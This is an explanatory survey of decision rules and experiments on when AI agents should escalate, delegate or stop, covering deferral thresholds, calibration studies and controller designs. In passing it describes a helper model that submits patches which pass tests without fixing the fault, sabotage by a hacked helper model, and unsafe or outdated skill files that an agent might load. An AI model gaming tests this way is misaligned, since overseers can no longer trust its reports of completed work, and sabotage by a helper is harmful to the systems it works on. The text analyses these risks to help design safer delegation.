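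Overconfidence about the parts has the opposite effect, and it compounds. If each of ten parts succeeds with probability 0.9 but the agent estimates 0.95, it expects the whole to succeed 60% of the time, when the true rate is 35%. Checks reduce this error as well. With a perfect check and one independent retry for each part, the agent would expect 98%, and the true rate would be 90%.

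## When handing a task over pays

An overconfident agent also delegates too rarely, because help seems to add little when the agent expects to succeed alone. How confident it needs to be to work alone depends on the resources help would use, the damage a mistake would do, and how often the helper fails. The agent faces this choice before it starts and again at every later step, when it can still escalate (delegate to someone more capable or with more authority).

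### The deferral threshold

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. Suppose that a correct result costs nothing, a wrong one costs *w*, and escalating costs *e* and always leads to a correct result. An agent that is right with probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)*w* on average if it acts and *e* if it escalates, so it should

escalate if *p* < 1 − *e*/*w*.

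The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a person needs 15 minutes to review a decision and an hour to undo a wrong one, the threshold is 0.75. In the repair example, a correct result is worth 150 more than a wrong one, and delegating costs 20 more than attempting. If the stronger model never failed, the agent should delegate whenever *p* is below 1 − 20/150, or about 0.867.

Real helpers do fail. If the helper succeeds with probability *q*, the agent should

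escalate if *p* < *q* − *e*/*w*.

With *q* at 0.9, this gives the earlier threshold of 0.767. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule for a pair of classifiers has this form, and that Chow's rule is the special case of a perfect helper. In learning to defer, a related line of research, a system learns to classify and to hand over at the same time. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) provides a training objective whose ideal solution is the best deferral rule. The basic version of this objective adds no penalty for using the expert, so the system should defer whenever the expert is more likely than it is to be right.

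A biased estimate has the same effect as a wrong threshold. An agent that overestimates *p* by 0.2 keeps every repair whose true *p* is above 0.567, when it should keep only those above 0.767.

### Escalating part-way through

An agent learns about its chances as it works. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats escalation during an attempt as a problem of when to stop. At each step the weaker model produces some evidence, such as how sure it is of its next token, and the system updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

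log-odds of success now = log-odds at the start + sum of log(likelihood ratios so far).

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how common it is in successful runs divided by how common it is in failing ones. The system has to learn this ratio from past runs. If *p* is 0.6, the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. If the agent then sees something three times as common in failing runs, the odds drop to 0.5 and *p* to 0.33. A later observation twice as common in successful runs brings *p* back up to 0.5. This calculation assumes that the observations are independent once the outcome is fixed. Because successive tokens are not independent in this way, the system counts some of the evidence twice.

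If the agent compares escalating now with finishing the job alone, it should

escalate if *p* < *q* − (fee − cost of finishing the agent's own work)/*w*.

In the repair example, the threshold falls from 0.767 at the start to 0.733 by the end, when the agent has spent the 5 that an attempt costs. The agent should therefore be slightly more willing to keep a finished repair than to start one.

This rule is myopic because it leaves out what the agent could learn by working a little longer. At *p* = 0.6, the agent delegates at once, which is worth 60. Suppose instead that one fifth of the way through its own attempt, after spending 1, the agent will discover whether the repair is easy (*p* = 0.9) or hard (*p* = 0.3). It then finishes an easy repair, which is worth 80, or delegates a hard one, which is worth 59. Starting first is therefore worth 69.5 on average. New evidence does not change *p*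 on average, because *p* already accounts for the chances of good and bad signs, but it lets the agent choose whether to finish or delegate based on what it finds.

Shaikh simulated a weak model that takes 40 steps per task and can call a strong model. The simulation applies a penalty of 0.002 for each step, 0.15 for calling the strong model, and 1 for a wrong answer.

| Rule | Correct | Escalated | Average cost, including errors |
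|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.1% | 0% | 0.479 |
| Strong model every time | 90.1% | 100% | 0.249 |
| Myopic rule | 93.4% | 68% | 0.195 |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 40% | 0.151 |

The myopic threshold at the first step is 0.828, above the starting estimate of 0.60, so the system escalated 62% of tasks after a single token. Under the optimal policy, the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumps to 0.75. The penalty for one more step is so small that the weak model should carry on unless failure is nearly certain. When Shaikh made the penalty ten times as large, the optimal threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the weak model should hand over almost immediately. The combined systems beat the strong model in this simulation partly because the strong model has the same 90% chance of success on every task, which is unrealistic.

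### How much a wrong estimate costs

Shaikh also derives a limit on the loss from acting on an estimate instead of the best probability the evidence supports. The agent chooses wrongly only if the threshold lies between the two. The loss is then *w* times the distance from the true probability to the threshold, which can't exceed the distance from the true probability to the estimate. With the myopic threshold,

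average loss ≤ *w* × average error of the estimate.

If the agent's estimates are off by 0.1 on average, it loses at most 15 per repair.

The bound doesn't establish Shaikh's conclusion that better calibration matters more than a better decision rule, because it compares the myopic rule with good estimates to the same rule with bad ones. In the simulation the estimates were correct, and the myopic rule still did worse than the optimal one by 0.044 per task.

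Another simulation suggests that discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, matters as much as calibration. Shaikh made 30% of the weak model's failures produce the same kind of evidence as successes, and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. A perfectly calibrated system would have given tasks that looked like successes about a 0.83 probability of success, because 60% of all tasks were real successes and 12% were failures that resembled them. The system would still have kept those tasks, since the final threshold was 0.75. Shaikh warns that a low calibration error is not enough and recommends training on the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination.

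### Tests of part-way escalation

Shaikh then tried a simpler version on real models. The weak model was Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, the strong one had 7 billion, and the tasks were 257 short Python problems with tests. A small statistical model estimated the weak model's chance of success from running averages of its certainty about its tokens. When the estimate fell below 0.5, the system abandoned the weak model's answer and used the strong model's.

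The weak model alone solved 62.3% of the problems, and the strong model alone solved 80.9%. Part-way escalation solved 74.7%. It handed 37% of the problems to the strong model, on average 29% of the way through the answer. Handing over a random 37% would have solved about 69%, so a little under half of the improvement came from choosing which problems to hand over. Part-way escalation generated 2% fewer tokens than the weak model alone, whereas letting the weak model finish and then escalating its least certain answers solved 75.0% but generated 41% more.

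The saving over late escalation is probably real, since abandoned answers use fewer tokens. The comparison with the weak model alone is misleading because it counts a token from the larger model the same as one from the smaller. The test also covered only one benchmark and one pair of models, with a single answer per problem. Because it used a fixed threshold, it did not test the theory of when to wait. Waiting clearly improved the estimate, whose AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end.

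Results on longer tasks give some support to the idea. In *TACIT-Switch*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a system to decide when a cheap model should hand over a text-based household task to a stronger model, which continued from where the cheap one stopped. With this system, the models solved 159 of 274 tasks, compared with 137 at a similar cost when they always switched at one fixed step, chosen on separate tasks. Handing over at a nearby step could work as well, so picking the right tasks may matter more than picking the exact moment.

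### Default thresholds in eight models

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured where language models set the threshold when they aren't given the costs. The models made predictions from records of real human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each prompt included a simple rule and its accuracy, for instance that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loan. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

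All the models escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. The last column of the table shows how bad a mistake would have to be for that accuracy to be the right threshold, calculated by applying Chow's rule in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, relative to escalating |
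|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | – |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't specify any costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious agent, even if it didn't want one. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

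The models' escalation rates also implied different estimates of their own accuracy. When the prompt left out the rule and its accuracy, the rates matched those for stated accuracies of 76% to 97%, while the models' actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. These implied estimates were only weakly related to the thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, was overconfident but still escalated most of the time.

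DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong decision is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often the models chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
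| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the costs and the chance to reason about them. Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. Qwen then chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

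That training taught the model to calculate with a given accuracy, but not to estimate its own. When the prompt omitted the accuracy, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly with it. When an error was penalized four times as heavily as escalating, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. A coding agent's prompt doesn't include an accuracy figure unless someone supplies an estimate.

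### Whether models choose rationally given their estimates

Such varied thresholds seem hard to reconcile with Barkan and colleagues' finding that models choose roughly rationally given their own inflated estimates. Part of the difference may be that the contract experiment stated its payoffs, whereas a model that isn't given the costs has to assume some. GPT-5-mini improved when it was given the costs, which fits this explanation.

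But telling a model the payoffs is often not enough. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The confidence needed to justify an answer therefore ranged from 9% to 99%. The models answered nearly every question, from very easy to very hard, whatever the penalty. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

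These findings are compatible, because Barkan and colleagues kept the payoffs fixed and allowed each model its own degree of risk aversion. In that design, a model with a fixed threshold would look rational as long as it accepted the contracts in which it had the most confidence. Changing the penalty instead tests whether a model requires more confidence when more is at stake. Most models did not, though reasoning about a stated cost and a stated accuracy helped the two that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested.

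*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests a less favorable interpretation of the contract experiment. Models answered questions and rated their confidence before learning that they could withdraw their answers. The ratings predicted withdrawal better than they predicted correctness. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that the models' token probabilities could account for, the remainder still predicted withdrawal but barely predicted correctness. A model's estimates and choices may therefore agree because both reflect its readiness to commit, rather than because it bases its choices on its estimates.

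An operator can avoid the problem by taking the model's estimate and applying the threshold in ordinary software. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tried this on the hardest questions with penalties of 10 or more, and it improved the average score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's rose from −0.688 to −0.004, on a scale where a wrong answer loses about one point. But the estimates were so inflated that every score was still negative, below the zero a model would get by declining every question.

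### Why the agent's own confidence is not enough

Using a fixed threshold for *p* also means assuming that the helper is equally good at every task. In the repair example, the stronger model has a 0.9 probability of success on every repair. Suppose instead that it succeeds on 97% of easy repairs and 83% of hard ones, which is still 90% overall. The agent can again spend 4 on the test that tells the two kinds apart.

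| | Easy repair | Hard repair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 80 | −10 | 35 |
| Delegate | 70.5 | 49.5 | 60 |
| Better of the two | 80 | 49.5 | 64.75 |

The test raises the average from 60 to 64.75, so it is worth only 0.75 after subtracting its cost. It was worth 6 with a helper that was equally good at both kinds of repair, and also with the old version of the program, worth 60. The test is worth less now because the agent gains from it only by keeping the easy repairs, and this helper is also very good at those.

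In that case, a failed attempt also lowers the stronger model's estimated chance of success from 0.9 to about 0.85. Trying the repair on a disposable copy and then delegating is therefore worth about 76, not the 79 calculated earlier.

In this example the agent should still hand over the repairs it is least sure of, but that changes if some repairs are very unlikely to succeed whichever model attempts them. Suppose the agent has a 0.1 chance of fixing a fault in undocumented hardware, and the stronger model has a 0.15 chance. An agent that considers only its own confidence will delegate this repair before any other and lose 52.5 on average, when it should decline the repair.

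According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, an agent can use its confidence alone to decide when to hand over a task if and only if its chance of success ranks tasks in the same order as its advantage over the helper. This holds whenever the helper's chance of success is the same on every task. It can fail if the helper is a specialist, if the answers marked as correct are unreliable for some tasks, or if the tasks differ from those the models trained on.

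One experiment paired a general image classifier with a larger one that specialized in dogs. When the general classifier deferred on low confidence, it sent the specialist pictures of other things, which the specialist was worse at classifying. Deferral worked better when a small network was trained to predict, from the general classifier's output, when the specialist would be right and the general classifier wrong. The network had no advantage when both classifiers were generalists, and in one case it overfitted its training examples and did badly on new ones. Training such a network for a coding agent would require a record of the agent and the helper attempting the same repairs, which few operators are likely to have.

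In Shaikh's data, the two models' failures overlapped strongly. The larger Qwen model solved 154 of the 160 problems that the smaller one solved, but only 54 of the 97 that it failed. The larger model's overall success rate of 81% therefore overstates its chance of solving a problem that the smaller one failed, which was 56%. Both models failed the other 43 problems, so no way of choosing between them could have solved more than 83.3% of the full set.

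Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong on a multiple-choice law test, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between more accurate models, and between models that share characteristics. An agent should therefore be wary of treating a second model's agreement as independent confirmation. But for 98.4% of the law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so delegating could still help an agent that knew which model to ask.

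### Trust in the source of help

A helper can also be out of date or malicious. *Know When to Trust the Skill* (Unlu, 2026) proposes that an agent estimate its own ability separately from its trust in an outside source. In this design, called MESA-S, the agent chooses among "skills", which are files of instructions or scripts that it can load. Before loading a skill, the agent reads a short card that describes when to use the skill, how to check quickly whether the agent needs it, and how trustworthy its source is.

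Unlu tested the design through prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 150 items, a third of which tested whether the model would reject relevant but unsafe or outdated skills. The model got none of these right with an ordinary prompt and all of them right with the full design. It got half right without the trust check and 80% right without the quick check of need. Merging the two kinds of confidence made no difference. The results support checking the source, but not the idea that two estimates work better than one, though Unlu says this test could not detect such a benefit. A perfect score on 150 short items also suggests they were too easy to show how the design would perform in real work.

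An agent can include distrust in an expected-value calculation if it separates sabotage from ordinary failure. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the stronger model's provider has been hacked, and that a hacked model would do damage worth 1,000. Delegating is then worth 0.98 × 60 − 0.02 × 1,025, or 38.3, barely more than the 35 from attempting the task. Lowering the stronger model's success rate by 2% instead would have given 57.3. The choice depends heavily on the 2%, and nobody has a reliable figure for it.

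### Helpers with different aims

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is rational. It distinguishes how accurate the helper is, how closely the helper's values match the delegator's, and which options and problems the helper has access to (its reach).

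In one of their examples, Alice can leave a box shut and get 0, or open it and get −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she decides for herself, she opens it and averages 2. She could instead delegate to Bob, who can rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box before deciding. If he shared her aims, he would leave the box shut whenever he had ruled out the 8, and she would average 2.33. But Bob acts as though opening the box were worth either 4 more or 3 less than it is, with equal probability, so she averages 1.92 by delegating. She should decide for herself, because Bob's different aims lower her average by 0.42 and his information raises it by only 0.33.

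With smaller differences, or better information, she should delegate. The same is true of repairs. Suppose a stronger model can do 95% of them, but one time in ten it submits a patch that passes the tests without fixing the fault. Its effective success rate is then 0.855, and delegating is still worth 53.25. For a single kind of task, the agent needs to know only the probability that the helper will deliver what the delegator wants, whatever causes the failures.

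Delegating to a helper with different aims can be worth it if the helper can do things the agent can't. For example, the helper may have the hardware needed for a repair that the agent would otherwise have to decline. But that hardware may also let the helper do more damage, which can count against delegating.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every possible decision has a much stricter condition. If the delegator knows exactly what the helper believes and wants, but would still rank two options differently from the helper, then the helper will pick the worse one in some decision between just those two. Delegating everything therefore requires almost complete agreement. This supports giving an agent authority over particular kinds of task. A good record on repairs, for example, is a poor reason to let a helper manage the company's accounts.

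The general approach is sound, but one example is flawed. Alice pays Bob $50 to decide about a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and the scoring method favours hiring him. Bob's information could raise her average payoff by at most about $29, so she would lose money by hiring him even if he shared her aims perfectly.

### Authority and accountability

Delegation also changes who may act and who is responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to shrink at each handover, so that a helper repairing one module receives write access only to that module. They would also make each agent responsible for the work it delegates. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the work to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for it.

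A long chain of delegation can leave nobody clearly responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human to renew its authority. They also warn against putting people into a chain merely to take the blame for outcomes they can't control.

Some of this fits easily into the joint rule. Negotiating terms, monitoring a helper and checking its work all add to the overhead of delegating, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that small, safe tasks may not justify it. Limiting the helper's permissions reduces the possible loss.

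Requests to human reviewers need more care, because people who receive too many start to approve them without thinking. Suppose a reviewer catches mistakes well enough to give *q* = 0.95 with 20 requests a day, but only 0.8 with 100. At the stakes in the repair example, the threshold for escalating then falls from about 0.82 to 0.67. An agent that treats *q* as fixed can send requests that each look worthwhile but together make the reviewer much less useful. It should treat the reviewer's attention as a shared budget, like tokens.

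Accountability determines whose losses enter the calculation. If a wrong repair causes a loss of 50 and customers bear 40 of it, a company that counts only its own 10 will value an attempt at 110*p* − 15. The break-even point then falls from 0.37 to 0.14, and the agent will attempt many repairs that do more harm than good overall. Such a company might also escalate to a human reviewer who catches nothing, because the reviewer then takes the blame. Applying the expected-value rule won't reveal either problem, since the losses are inputs to it. Someone has to decide outside the calculation which losses count, and liability rules are one way to make a company count them.

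Authority is better treated as a limit on the agent's options than as another penalty for it to weigh. If a designer instead subtracted, say, 50 from the agent's payoff for making a repair without the required approval, an agent as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro would still expect a large gain, so it would go ahead even with repairs that lose value on average. A firm requirement to ask doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of *p*, so it still works when that estimate is badly wrong. The drawback is that the agent must sometimes wait for approval of a repair it would have got right, and the delay can do serious damage when the fault is urgent.

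## Controllers that make the choice while the work runs

A long repair may take an agent hundreds of steps. After each one, the controller must choose whether to carry on, check the work, get help or stop. Designers have built controllers in three main ways. Some train the working model itself to reason at length only where this is likely to help. Others prompt a separate controller to list the options and judge what each is worth. Still others train a model to split up and hand out work, using the results of whole tasks as the training signal.

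These designs differ in how closely they follow the theory. A controller estimates the value of computation if, before a step, it predicts, even roughly, what the step will add and what resources it will use. Without such a prediction, a controller may still choose well, but it only behaves as if it had estimated the value.

### Training a model to reason where it pays

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turn the value of computation into a training reward. The computation is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers a question. Its benefit is the increase in the probability that the model gives to the correct answer:

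reward = log(probability of the correct answer with the chain) − log(probability without it) − *γ* × (tokens in the chain),

where *γ* is the price of a token, set at 0.1.

Together, the first two terms give the amount by which the chain reduced the logarithmic penalty in Tuisov's result about forecasts. However, the reward is measured after the computation, using the correct answer, whereas the theory's value of computation has to be forecast beforehand.

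Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning. A chain of 40 tokens raises this to 0.8, and another of 60 tokens raises it to 0.9. The benefits are 1.39 and 1.50, and the length penalties are 4 and 6, so the rewards are −2.61 and −4.50. The shorter chain has the higher reward, but both rewards are negative, so a reasoner that followed the theory literally would answer without reasoning. The training doesn't teach the model to do this, because it compares chains only with each other. The model writes four chains for each question, and the researchers fine-tune it on those with above-average rewards, repeating this for five rounds. The penalty per token therefore determines how strongly the training favours short chains, but not whether reasoning is worthwhile at all.

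De Sabbata and colleagues tested the method on questions in science, common sense, mathematics and logic. They compared it with prompting and with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any chain of reasoning that led to a correct answer.

| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled, %) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Prompted to reason | 34.8 | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4 | 223 |
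| | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1 | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Prompted to reason | 56.4 | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9 | 215 |
| | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5 | 146 |

The reward cut token use by 23% and 32% compared with STaR. Accuracy was slightly higher too, but within the margin of error.

A model could achieve this by reasoning less about everything, so De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions each model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. The smaller model's chains were 50% shorter on the easy questions, compared with 34% under STaR. The larger model's were 36% shorter under both methods, so the new reward shortened its chains without making the model more selective. On unfamiliar exam questions, the larger model again used fewer tokens than under STaR, but its accuracy was 3.8 points lower.

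When the trained Llama models answer a question, they rely only on behavior that earned a high reward in training. Unlike Callaway and colleagues' learned policy, which calculates a value for every computation it considers, they don't calculate a value for their next reasoning step.

It is unclear how to train a coding agent this way, because the reward requires a known answer whose probability the model can compute, and a bug can have many correct fixes. De Sabbata and colleagues also note that an agent's reward would have to include a penalty for tool calls.

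### The Meta-Reasoning Agent

Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, use prompts instead of training. Their Meta-Reasoning Agent has separate workers and a controller that runs through four stages before each round of work:

1. **Assess.** The controller reads the workers' new reports and rewrites a short account of the run. For a mathematical proof, it might record that the main argument looks sound but one lemma is unverified.
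2. **Propose.** It lists possible next steps, such as checking the lemma or trying a different proof. It does not see the remaining budget at this stage, so that it won't dismiss expensive ideas too early.
3. **Evaluate.** It now sees the budget, weighs each option's expected gain against its cost, rates the option as high, medium or low value, and recommends what to do.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results each worker will see, or it submits a stored answer and stops.

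The third stage gives a crude estimate of the value of computation, because it relies on a prompted judgement that is not based on probabilities. Dahal and colleagues do not test whether options rated "high" add more than options rated "low", which is a large gap given how badly models predict their own success.

The stopping rule is also looser than the theory's. For programming tasks, the controller's instructions in the prompt are to continue while budget remains if another assignment would "add more than nothing". This makes sense on a benchmark, where unused calls are worthless, but a company that pays for every call should stop earlier.

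Dahal and colleagues compared the system with a Direct Control Agent that uses the same models, workers and budget, but chooses each action in a single call, given the whole history. In ProgramBench, one of the four benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Its ProgramBench score is the share of hidden tests the new program passes. The budget was 1,200 model calls on ProgramBench and 100 on the others, including the controller's own calls. Each cell gives the score under direct control, then under meta-reasoning.

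| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |
| Olympiad-style proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |

Meta-reasoning scored higher in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark. Several individual gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the proof benchmark has only 30 problems. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the system also beat OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, which scored 58.0.

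Both systems had the same call allowance on ProgramBench. Direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18% of it, or roughly 216 calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used at least 89%, or about 1,070. The agent's 7.8-point improvement therefore took about five times as many calls, or around 110 extra calls per point.

Direct control might not have done much better by working longer. With Opus 4.8, it went from 376 calls to 768 as the budget grew, but its score rose only from 62.7 to 65.3. The Meta-Reasoning Agent seems to be better at finding useful work to do with a large budget.

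The advantage disappears with a small budget. At 400 calls on ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6 with Opus 4.8, against 62.7 for direct control, and it was slightly behind with GPT-5.5. Every cycle takes at least four controller calls before any worker starts. On the three reasoning benchmarks, a worker is a single call, so a controller that starts four workers per cycle uses half its budget on control. Coordination similarly used up the budget of Kim and colleagues' Minecraft teams.

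Part of the gain may come from better judgement of finished work. With Gemini on the proofs, the workers' own confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.55), while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. The difference was smaller for the other two models. The shorter account of the run may also help, since direct control's history sometimes exceeded a million characters. Dahal and colleagues changed the stages, the history and the access to stored results together, so their comparison cannot show which of these mattered or whether rating the options helped.

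The controller did worse than direct control on chess problems. The runs that Dahal and colleagues sampled suggest that extra checking led it to abandon correct answers.

*CoT²-Meta* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the valuation numerical. Its controller scores each partial line of reasoning by combining its confidence in the outcome with a rating of the steps so far. It then extends, drops or repairs the line, gives an answer, or abstains. The reported results are hard to believe. The system scores 92.8% on a mathematics benchmark with a budget of 16 calls, but only 85.3% in another test with 64 calls. With four calls it scores 62.4%, far below the 78.5% the paper reports for a single ordinary chain of thought. Unless someone can reconcile these results, they are not usable evidence for numerical scores.

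### Training a model to delegate

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, introduces Agent Swarm, in which a main agent acts as the controller, creating sub-agents and giving them work to do in parallel. Moonshot trained the main agent by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. The sub-agents' weights stay fixed, which avoids having to work out which of many agents deserves credit for a correct answer.

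According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, the reward has three parts. The first rewards the quality of the final result. The second rewards running sub-agents in parallel, because an untrained main agent tends to do everything in sequence, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". The third rewards subtasks that the sub-agents complete, because the main agent could otherwise earn the second part by starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The Decoder reports that the training encourages parallel work in its early stages.

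The parallelism reward encourages the main agent to try running helpers in parallel, an option it would otherwise neglect. It serves the same purpose as the random exploration in Lieder and Griffiths' model of how people learn strategies. But an agent that kept responding to this reward would use too many helpers, because parallel work has no value in itself.

The training measures time in critical steps, the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Suppose the main agent takes two steps and then starts three sub-agents in parallel, which take 4, 6 and 10 steps. The total is 22 steps, but only 12 are critical. A fourth sub-agent that also takes 10 steps would add no critical steps, although its tokens would still cost money. A main agent trained this way therefore learns to save time but may waste money.

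Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* page reports that in broad web searches, Agent Swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach the same performance. In the company's internal evaluations, Agent Swarm also cut running time by 80%. The reward and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, but this is weak evidence that parallel work improved the results, because the reward includes a bonus for parallel work.

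In *SwarmBench*, Kimi K2.5 kept more sub-agents running at once than any other model, but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no industrial system other than Kimi K2.5 whose developer had publicly disclosed training the main agent by reinforcement learning. It adds that the developer, Moonshot, has not released enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

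*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to delegate by imitation. The researchers wrote detailed instructions for a main agent that answers research questions with the help of sub-agents. The main agent had to tell each sub-agent why its subtask mattered and what was already known, and each sub-agent had to cite its sources so that the main agent could check them. The researchers ran models under these instructions, kept the runs that ended in a correct answer and had no faults such as invented citations, and fine-tuned a small open-weight model on them. The sub-agents are copies of the same model, each with a fresh context, so they add space for context but no extra ability.

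Before training, the small model never delegated, even with the tool and the full instructions. It scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-research questions, and the trained version scored 68.1%. With delegation switched off, the trained model still scored 52.0% on a sample of 200 questions, compared with 43.5% for the original. Roughly a third of the improvement therefore seems to come from better research in general rather than from delegation.

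A larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, benefited from delegation without training. On 200 BrowseComp questions, it scored 47.7% without sub-agents, 50.0% with the delegation tool and a bare description of it, and 57.7% with the full instructions.

Lan and colleagues' training does not penalize the use of sub-agents. A run that used ten sub-agents where one would have been enough passes the filter as easily as a run that used one. The model learns what successful delegation looks like, but not when delegation is worth the extra computation. It does adjust how much it delegates to the kind of task. More than 70% of the main agent's tool calls on BrowseComp started a sub-agent, compared with 43% to 51% on two benchmarks that involve more calculation.

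Neither Agent Swarm nor SearchSwarm requires an explicit estimate of the chance of success or the value of the next step. Each can learn to delegate searches but not short calculations, because runs with that pattern tended to earn a reward or pass the filter.

### When control costs more than it adds

A controller can be expensive even if it costs almost nothing to run. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) tested Jev as a controller for an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and typed commands into a terminal. Jev is a small model that chooses from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each, at about $0.00008 per decision. When the agent seemed stuck, and at every tenth step, Jev could let it continue, advise it to investigate or recover, or abandon the run. When the agent asked to finish, Jev could agree or tell it to verify its work first.

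Vats compared Jev with no controller, with fixed rules, with the language model Claude Haiku 5.5, and with a placebo that chose at random, using the frequencies of Jev's choices in earlier runs. Each controller handled 63 attempts at 21 tasks.

| Controller | Attempts passed | Cost per attempt | Requests to verify per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | $0.177 | – |
| Placebo | 71.4% | $0.156 | 0.33 |
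| Jev | 73.0% | $0.206 | 0.51 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | $0.191 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | $0.213 | 1.30 |

In a task-by-task comparison, Jev raised the cost by 19% without changing the pass rate. Its own fees were 0.11% of spending, so nearly all of the increase came from extra work by the agent.

When the agent tried to finish, Jev's probabilities separated successes from failures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78, against about 0.6 for the rules and for Haiku. But the probabilities were far too low, averaging 0.50 when 87% of those runs were correct. Even among the runs that Jev rated below 0.5, 79% were correct, so most of its requests to verify made the agent recheck correct work. Abandoning hopeless runs was the only option that could have saved much money, and no controller ever chose it. Without a controller, 10 of the 17 failures ended only when the agent hit a time or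 spending limit.

Jev clearly increased the cost, by about 3 cents per attempt, but this doesn't show whether it was worth using. If a completed task is worth $3, a rise of one percentage point in the pass rate would cover the extra cost, and an experiment of this size could not detect changes much smaller than 12 points. Vats also concludes from the placebo that the cost rose because of the choices Jev made, not merely because it intervened. However, the placebo asked for verification less often than Jev did, so the frequency of those requests may explain part of the difference.

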